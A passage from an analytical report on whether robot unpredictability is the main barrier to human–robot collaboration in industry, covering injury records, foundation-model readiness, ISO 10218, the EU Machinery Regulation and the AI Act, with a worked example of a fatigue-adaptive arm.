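*Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (Lopez, Aycard and colleagues, 2026), a recent laboratory paper, has the same gap. The researchers argue that people need robots whose behaviour is understandable, predictable and comfortable, and they treat this under fluency and acceptability. They gave an arm four styles of movement by combining a high or low speed limit with a long or short distance from the person. They measured how people saw the styles with ten pairs of adjectives, such as aggressive and gentle, smooth and rough, or confident and hesitant, but did not include a pair for predictable and unpredictable.

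"Trust" in factory surveys can also mean different things. In *Success factors for introducing industrial human-robot interaction in practice*, Kopp, Baumgartner and Kinkel (2021) surveyed practitioners and found that an appropriate level of trust in the robot was one of the important factors, alongside occupational safety and fear of job loss. At the company Pietrykowski and Folster mention, the workers who resisted robots distrusted their employer's plans. Improving a robot's motion may not affect that kind of distrust.

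To help judge how much the other obstacles depend on predictability, we can ask which objections to the robot would disappear if a worker always knew exactly what it would do over the next few seconds.

A sharp tool would still be dangerous. The International Federation of Robotics says that a process in which a cobot uses one is unsafe however slowly the cobot moves, and that a moving part with sharp edges needs some form of fence. The payback period, the managers' objection to recording and the fear of losing jobs would also remain. Only the objections about surprise would disappear, such as a worker's nervousness near an arm that gives no sign of where it is heading, or the risk of pushing against a plate just as it starts to move.

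The assessor's problem would also partly remain, because the assessor must approve all of the robot's future movements before it starts work, and a worker's knowledge of the next movement doesn't help with that. The assessor needs limits on speed, force and reach. A robot without such limits could fail the assessment even if a clear display let its partner anticipate it, and a robot that moved at random within tight limits could pass and still baffle its partner. So when a firm reports that a responsive robot was too hard to certify, it may be describing the designer's difficulty in bounding the robot's behaviour rather than the partner's difficulty in anticipating it, which is what the claim is about.

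Predictability therefore accounts for a fair share of "safety" and "trust" as obstacles, but nobody has measured how much. It would be the main obstacle only if it accounted for most of both, and if safety and trust together outweighed cost and cycle time.

### What injury records can show

Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, searched the severe injury reports that employers file with the US workplace safety regulator and found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022. Fixed robots were involved in 54 of these accidents, which caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 accidents involved mobile robots and mostly caused fractures of the legs and feet.

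Deaths are rarer. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41, or between one and two a year. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance.

That 78% shouldn't be read as the share caused by unexpected motion, because workers can be struck for quite different reasons. The robot may have malfunctioned, a colleague may have restarted it, or the worker may have thought it was switched off when it was only waiting for a signal. The worker may also have known it was running but misjudged its reach. All of these people failed to anticipate the robot, but locking off the power before maintenance would protect most of them, while a more legible controller would help mainly the person who misjudged a running robot. A technician inside a fenced cell is also not collaborating with the robot, so even an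 exact count of unexpected movements would be little guide to how people and robots work on a shared task.

The US severe injury reports give a short account of each event, with codes for the injury, the body part and the source. They have no field for what the worker expected. They cover only severe non-fatal injuries: amputations, the loss of an eye and admissions to hospital. They therefore don't record a worker who pulls a hand away in time, or one who pushes hesitantly all day because the plate sometimes lurches. The federal reports also omit most accidents in the many states that run their own safety programmes.

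The records also lack the hours that people worked beside adaptive and fixed cobots, which an analyst would need to compare their risks. Even if 1,000 adaptive cobots ran for a year without a severe injury, a standard statistical rule would still allow a true rate as high as 3 severe injuries per 1,000 robots a year. So few robots work jointly with people that even this test is hard to run. The records support ordinary precautions around robots that may start moving, but they can't show whether hidden estimates or online adaptation make those precautions more necessary.

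### How ready learned control is for industry

Much of the recent interest in adaptive robots comes from robotic foundation models, large learned models that can control many kinds of robot and take on new tasks with little extra engineering. In March 2026, Kube and colleagues, two of whom work at Siemens, drew up 149 criteria for industrial use and applied them to 324 models that can handle objects, for a total of 48,276 judgements. They used language models to make these judgements conservatively and checked the method against experts.

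They found industrial maturity "limited and uneven". Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and a model that did well in one area typically lacked what it needed in others. The conservative method may miss abilities that developers have not documented, and publications rose so steeply in 2025 that any such assessment will quickly become outdated. But the gaps are in safety, real-time operation, perception, interaction and the cost of integration, and high scores on research benchmarks would not close them.

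Kube and colleagues also sort control methods into five levels. Robots at the first level follow fixed trajectories or simple triggers. Those at the second adjust parameters from sensor readings, those at the third use controllers learned for one task, and those at the fourth use foundation models. At the fifth level, a robot would take on a new task from instructions or a demonstration, as a human operator does. To reach that level, foundation models still need robust online adaptation and safe operation under uncertainty.

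A robot can therefore use learned control without continuing to learn. A developer can train a foundation model, freeze it and load it onto a cobot. Its control rule then stays fixed, but the rule may depend on so many internal variables that a worker could not tell which had changed. If the worker found such a robot hard to anticipate, hidden state would be the cause.

Kube and colleagues also think that a lack of robust, adaptive and intuitive control increasingly limits the usefulness of cobots. This counts against the claim because it implies that factories suffer from too little adaptation. Both views could be right, since a robot might need to adapt before it is worth buying for short production runs, and its adaptation might then make it hard to work with. But firms would run into the lack of capable control before that difficulty.

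### If adaptive robots are missing from the data

Few adaptive robots work beside people, so the lack of complaints about them in factories doesn't show that they are predictable. Workers can't report that a robot relearned its behaviour overnight if no robot in the plant does that. Their rarity also doesn't show that firms fear unpredictable behaviour. That may be the reason, but firms may instead find the robots too expensive, too slow or unfinished.

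Early obstacles also keep firms from discovering later ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that a cobot could in principle help a person at 100 workstations. The robot would be too slow to pay for itself at 70 of them and too hard for the worker to predict at 60, and the two problems are unrelated.

| Problems at the workstation | Workstations |
|---|---|
| Too slow only | 28 |
| Too hard to predict only | 18 |
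| Both | 42 |
| Neither | 12 |

A manager usually checks the payback first and stops there if it fails. A survey would then list slowness as the obstacle at 70 workstations and poor predictability at 18, almost a fourfold difference. Yet fixing only the slowness would make 28 more workstations usable, fixing only the unpredictability would add 18, and fixing both would add 88. Slowness is still the bigger obstacle in this example, but the survey greatly exaggerates its lead. A low rank for predictability therefore doesn't prove that the problem is small, and a firm might discover this only after solving its cost problem.

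The available field evidence still counts against calling unpredictability the main obstacle. Firms say they choose robots based on payback, speed, ease of programming and the safety of the whole application, and they have mostly avoided the kinds of collaboration in which a robot's hidden estimates or adaptation could cause trouble. To show that unpredictability keeps them away, researchers would need to study projects that firms considered and rejected, including the price, speed and safety assessment of each, and ask whether a robot that announced its next movement would have changed the decision.

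## What safety standards and European law require

Before a firm in Europe puts a cobot to work, someone must predict how it might harm a person and show that the risk is acceptable. Standards and law set out who must make these predictions and what they must cover. Most concern the worst the robot could do, which its maker must establish in advance, and very few concern what the worker can predict about its next movement.

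### Approving the application, not the robot

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. New editions of both parts came out in February 2025, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine and leaves the hazards of particular uses, such as welding, to Part 2 (ISO, 2025). Part 2 covers the application and the cell around it.

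Part 2 does not use the term "collaborative robot", Packaging News notes. Only an application can be collaborative, and it includes the robot and its gripper, the workpieces, the task program and any supporting machinery, according to the automation supplier IDEC. The same arm might therefore pass with a rounded plastic cover in its gripper but fail with a sharp-edged steel plate. According to Analog Devices' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, any robot can work in a collaborative application if it has the right external equipment.

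The 2025 edition also includes the requirements for collaborative applications that were previously in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. ANSI, the American standards body, also lists a new test of maximum force for one class of robot. Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in 2011, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. IDEC notes that Part 2 has a new section on assessing contact between operators and the application's moving parts.

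A collaborative application can protect people by keeping the robot far enough away to stop before anyone reaches it. In simplified form, the distance it needs is

person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + safety margin

Suppose a robot moving at 0.5 m/s takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake steadily to a halt, while a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. The person covers 64 cm in that time, and the robot covers 5 cm before it starts braking and 7.5 cm while it brakes, which makes about 77 cm before the margin is added. The assessor has to know the robot's speed and stopping time, but the person doesn't have to anticipate anything, because the calculation assumes that they walk straight at the arm.

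Someone fitting a plate with a robot has no such distance to keep, so the application has to limit the force of contact instead. If a brief collision compresses the body like a spring, the peak force is

speed × √(moving mass × stiffness of the contact)

An arm moving at 1 m/s would hit five times as hard as the same arm at 0.2 m/s. If the arm traps a finger against a pin, the injury also depends on how hard the motors keep pressing.

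If the robot's behaviour can change after commissioning, the assessor has to apply these limits to its whole range of behaviour, as with the variable-damping arm. The task program is part of the application, so a firm that changes the program changes what the assessor approved. If the robot adjusts itself, it is harder to tell when the application has changed, and European law deals with this more directly.

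### What the Machinery Regulation asks of a robot that changes

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. A correction published in July 2023 set that date, and the amendments of July 2026 did not change it.

Manufacturers can comply without following ISO 10218. But if they follow a standard that the European Commission has cited for the Regulation, the authorities presume that their machine meets the requirements the standard covers. According to its draft minutes, the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, heard in April that the Commission had not yet issued its first decision citing standards under the new Regulation. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* reports that the Commission intended to carry over the vast majority of existing standards.

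The Machinery Regulation allows machines to learn, within limits. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards foreseeable at the time of sale that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in intended ways. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and must prevent any change to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes during a learning phase. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time.

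These duties apply to the machine's manufacturer, which includes a factory that builds a machine for its own use. A firm that assembles its own collaborative cell may therefore have to predict how the robot could evolve.

One requirement deals directly with what the worker can predict. Where relevant, designers must adapt a machine with self-evolving behaviour or logic and varying levels of autonomy to "communicate its planned actions (such as what it is going to do and why)" in a way that operators can understand. The plate-carrying arm, for example, might communicate that it is about to pull to the right because it predicts that the worker is heading for the right-hand pins. The experiments described earlier suggest that knowing the planned movement would help the worker more than knowing the reason for it.

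This is strong evidence that lawmakers consider predictability important, but the duty is fairly weak. Designers must take it into account as one of several ergonomic principles for reducing discomfort, fatigue and stress, and it sets no test of whether operators have understood. A manufacturer could borrow a test from the t-predictability experiments by pausing the robot and asking people what it will do next.

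It is also unclear which robots the duty covers, because the Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025) says the term has caused considerable debate and reaches much further than many technologists might assume. On a narrow reading, it covers only machines that keep learning in use. A wider reading would also include models trained with machine learning and then frozen. The law firm Gowling WLG seems to take the wider view in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), which says that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need outside certification.

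The Regulation's preamble exempts software from outside certification if it cannot learn or evolve and only executes programmed functions. This favours the narrow reading for a frozen model but does not settle the question, because it is debatable whether a trained network is "programmed only" to do something. The Commission's official guide, which IBF Solutions expects in the last quarter of 2026, might help.

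On the narrow reading, the duty to communicate would not cover the plate-carrying controller, because its rule stays fixed even though its belief changes fifty times a second. Yet a worker might need an explanation from that robot more than from one that learns slowly overnight. This gap could be partly filled by another requirement, that a machine must clearly display which action it will perform if a single control device can produce several different ones. That rule suits the ambiguous knob in the Strasbourg cockpit, but it is debatable whether a steel plate that the worker pushes is a control device.

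### When an outside body has to check

Most manufacturers can assess their own machines, but the Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, when a component or built-in system has self-evolving behaviour, uses machine learning and ensures a safety function. For a built-in system, the outside assessment covers only that system, not the whole machine.

A robot would not need this assessment merely because it learned a worker's preferred order of trays, but it would if it used a continually learning camera system to decide whether a hand was in its path. According to the preamble, such systems depend on data and are opaque, autonomous and connected, which might considerably increase the probability and severity of harm. The concern about opacity resembles the worry about hidden states, but the remedy is for an expert to examine the system before sale, which doesn't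 help a worker anticipate its behaviour afterwards.

### The AI Act after July 2026

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, originally listed machinery among the products to which its requirements for high-risk AI would apply directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to another list from 27 July 2026. Little of the Act now applies to high-risk AI in machinery beyond the rule for classifying a system as high-risk, an article on testing in real-world conditions and a set of mainly final provisions. Its articles on supervised test schemes will apply once the law on machinery includes the high-risk requirements.

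The Commission must write those requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The French occupational-risk body EUROGIP explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should not then have to assess the same AI component separately under two laws. Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can rely on standards cited under the AI Act.

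*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, published in Social Europe, objects that this leaves a two-year gap without equivalent duties for AI safety components in machinery. The Machinery Regulation doesn't yet have equivalent rules on matters such as data governance and bias. But the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own high-risk duties for AI in products until 2 August 2028, so moving machinery to the other list prolongs the wait only if the Commission misses its deadline. The Machinery Regulation's rules on learning machines will apply in the meantime.

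The Omnibus also narrowed what counts as a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system meant solely for convenience or better performance has no safety function, but it can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger someone.

### An arm that responds to fatigue

Suppose a manufacturer sells an arm that becomes easier to push as its operator tires. The Machinery Regulation partly supports this aim, since it requires designers to allow for differences in operators' strength and stamina. As in the earlier example, the arm behaves like a 10 kg mass. The manufacturer has assessed it for damping between 60 and 100 newton-seconds per metre, with a fixed limiter that keeps its speed at or below 0.2 m/s.

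| Setting | Damping (N·s/m) | Speed under a 12 N push | Coasting distance after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested operator | 100 | 0.12 m/s | 1.2 cm |
| Tired operator, lowest assessed damping | 60 | 0.20 m/s | 3.3 cm |
| Outside the assessed range, limiter off | 30 | 0.40 m/s | 13.3 cm |

**If the change stays inside the limits**, the manufacturer has to show that the arm is safe at every damping from 60 to 100, however tired the operator is. A fault in the control logic must not create a hazard, so the arm also has to be safe when an electrode slips and the fatigue estimate is wrong. With the limiter working, the arm can't coast more than 3.3 cm. If the workstation is safe with that much coasting and with the force of a collision at 0.2 m/s, the manufacturer doesn't have to prove that the fatigue estimate is accurate for safety purposes.

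The manufacturer must prove that the limiter works independently of the estimate. If the limiter can't learn, the rule on self-evolving behaviour would not require a notified body to assess it. The change in damping would also not be a "substantial modification", because the manufacturer planned it.

Normally, a person must deliberately trigger any significant change in a machine's operating conditions, but a machine in automatic mode may make such a change itself if this creates no hazard. An arm that adjusts its own damping while responding to a person's push doesn't clearly fall under either rule, so the manufacturer would be wise to show that the adjustment creates no hazard, even during a push.

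The duty to tell the operator about the change depends on how the arm estimates fatigue. An arm that uses a fixed formula, such as the fatigue index V described earlier, probably has no self-evolving behaviour on the narrow reading. If the arm also learned each worker's endurance over several weeks, the duty would be more likely to apply, even though the operator would feel the same drop in damping.

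**If the change goes outside the limits**, the earlier assessment no longer shows that the arm is safe. Suppose the arm learns to lower its damping to 30 and can override its limiter. If the extra 10 cm of coasting could trap a hand, the manufacturer has sold a machine that doesn't comply, and must correct, withdraw or recall it. To allow a damping of 30, the manufacturer has to assess the arm again at that setting, perhaps with the fixture further away.

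Responsibility can shift if the factory makes the change instead. Suppose its engineers remove the limiter to save time, which the manufacturer had not foreseen, and the added risk requires a new protective device and changes to the safety control system to handle the device's signals. This is a substantial modification, so the factory takes on the manufacturer's legal duties and must carry out a new conformity assessment. But a change can increase risk without being a substantial modification, for example if it requires neither new protective devices nor measures to keep the machine stable and strong.

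The accuracy of the fatigue estimate matters much more if the arm uses it to protect the operator. A designer might have the arm slow down when it estimates that the operator is tired, on the theory that tired people move their hands away later. If the estimate is too low, the arm moves too fast for that person. The manufacturer would have to show that such errors are acceptably rare or that another safeguard covers them. If the estimator also keeps learning, a notified body has to assess it, and the system must be able to record data on its safety decisions and keep them for a year.

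### Bounded behaviour and predictable behaviour

An operator who learned the arm's response in the morning may let go of the part 1.2 cm before it reaches the pins. In the afternoon, with the damping at 60, the part coasts 3.3 cm and overshoots by about 2 cm. The arm stayed within every limit and may have hurt nobody, but the overshoot surprised the operator and perhaps scratched the part.

Limits reduce how uncertain the operator can be about the arm's speed. If the operator can distinguish five speeds between 0.12 and 0.20 m/s, their uncertainty can't exceed log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If the manufacturer narrows the range until the operator can distinguish only two speeds, the maximum falls to one bit. Limits alone can eliminate the uncertainty only by leaving one distinguishable speed, which in effect stops the arm from adapting to fatigue.

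An operator who noticed and understood a display of the current damping could predict the speed without a narrower range, but the display would not make a wider range safe. An operator who reads a damping of 30 can expect the part to coast 13 cm after a 12-newton push, but the manufacturer still has to make sure that nobody's hand can be trapped in those 13 cm.
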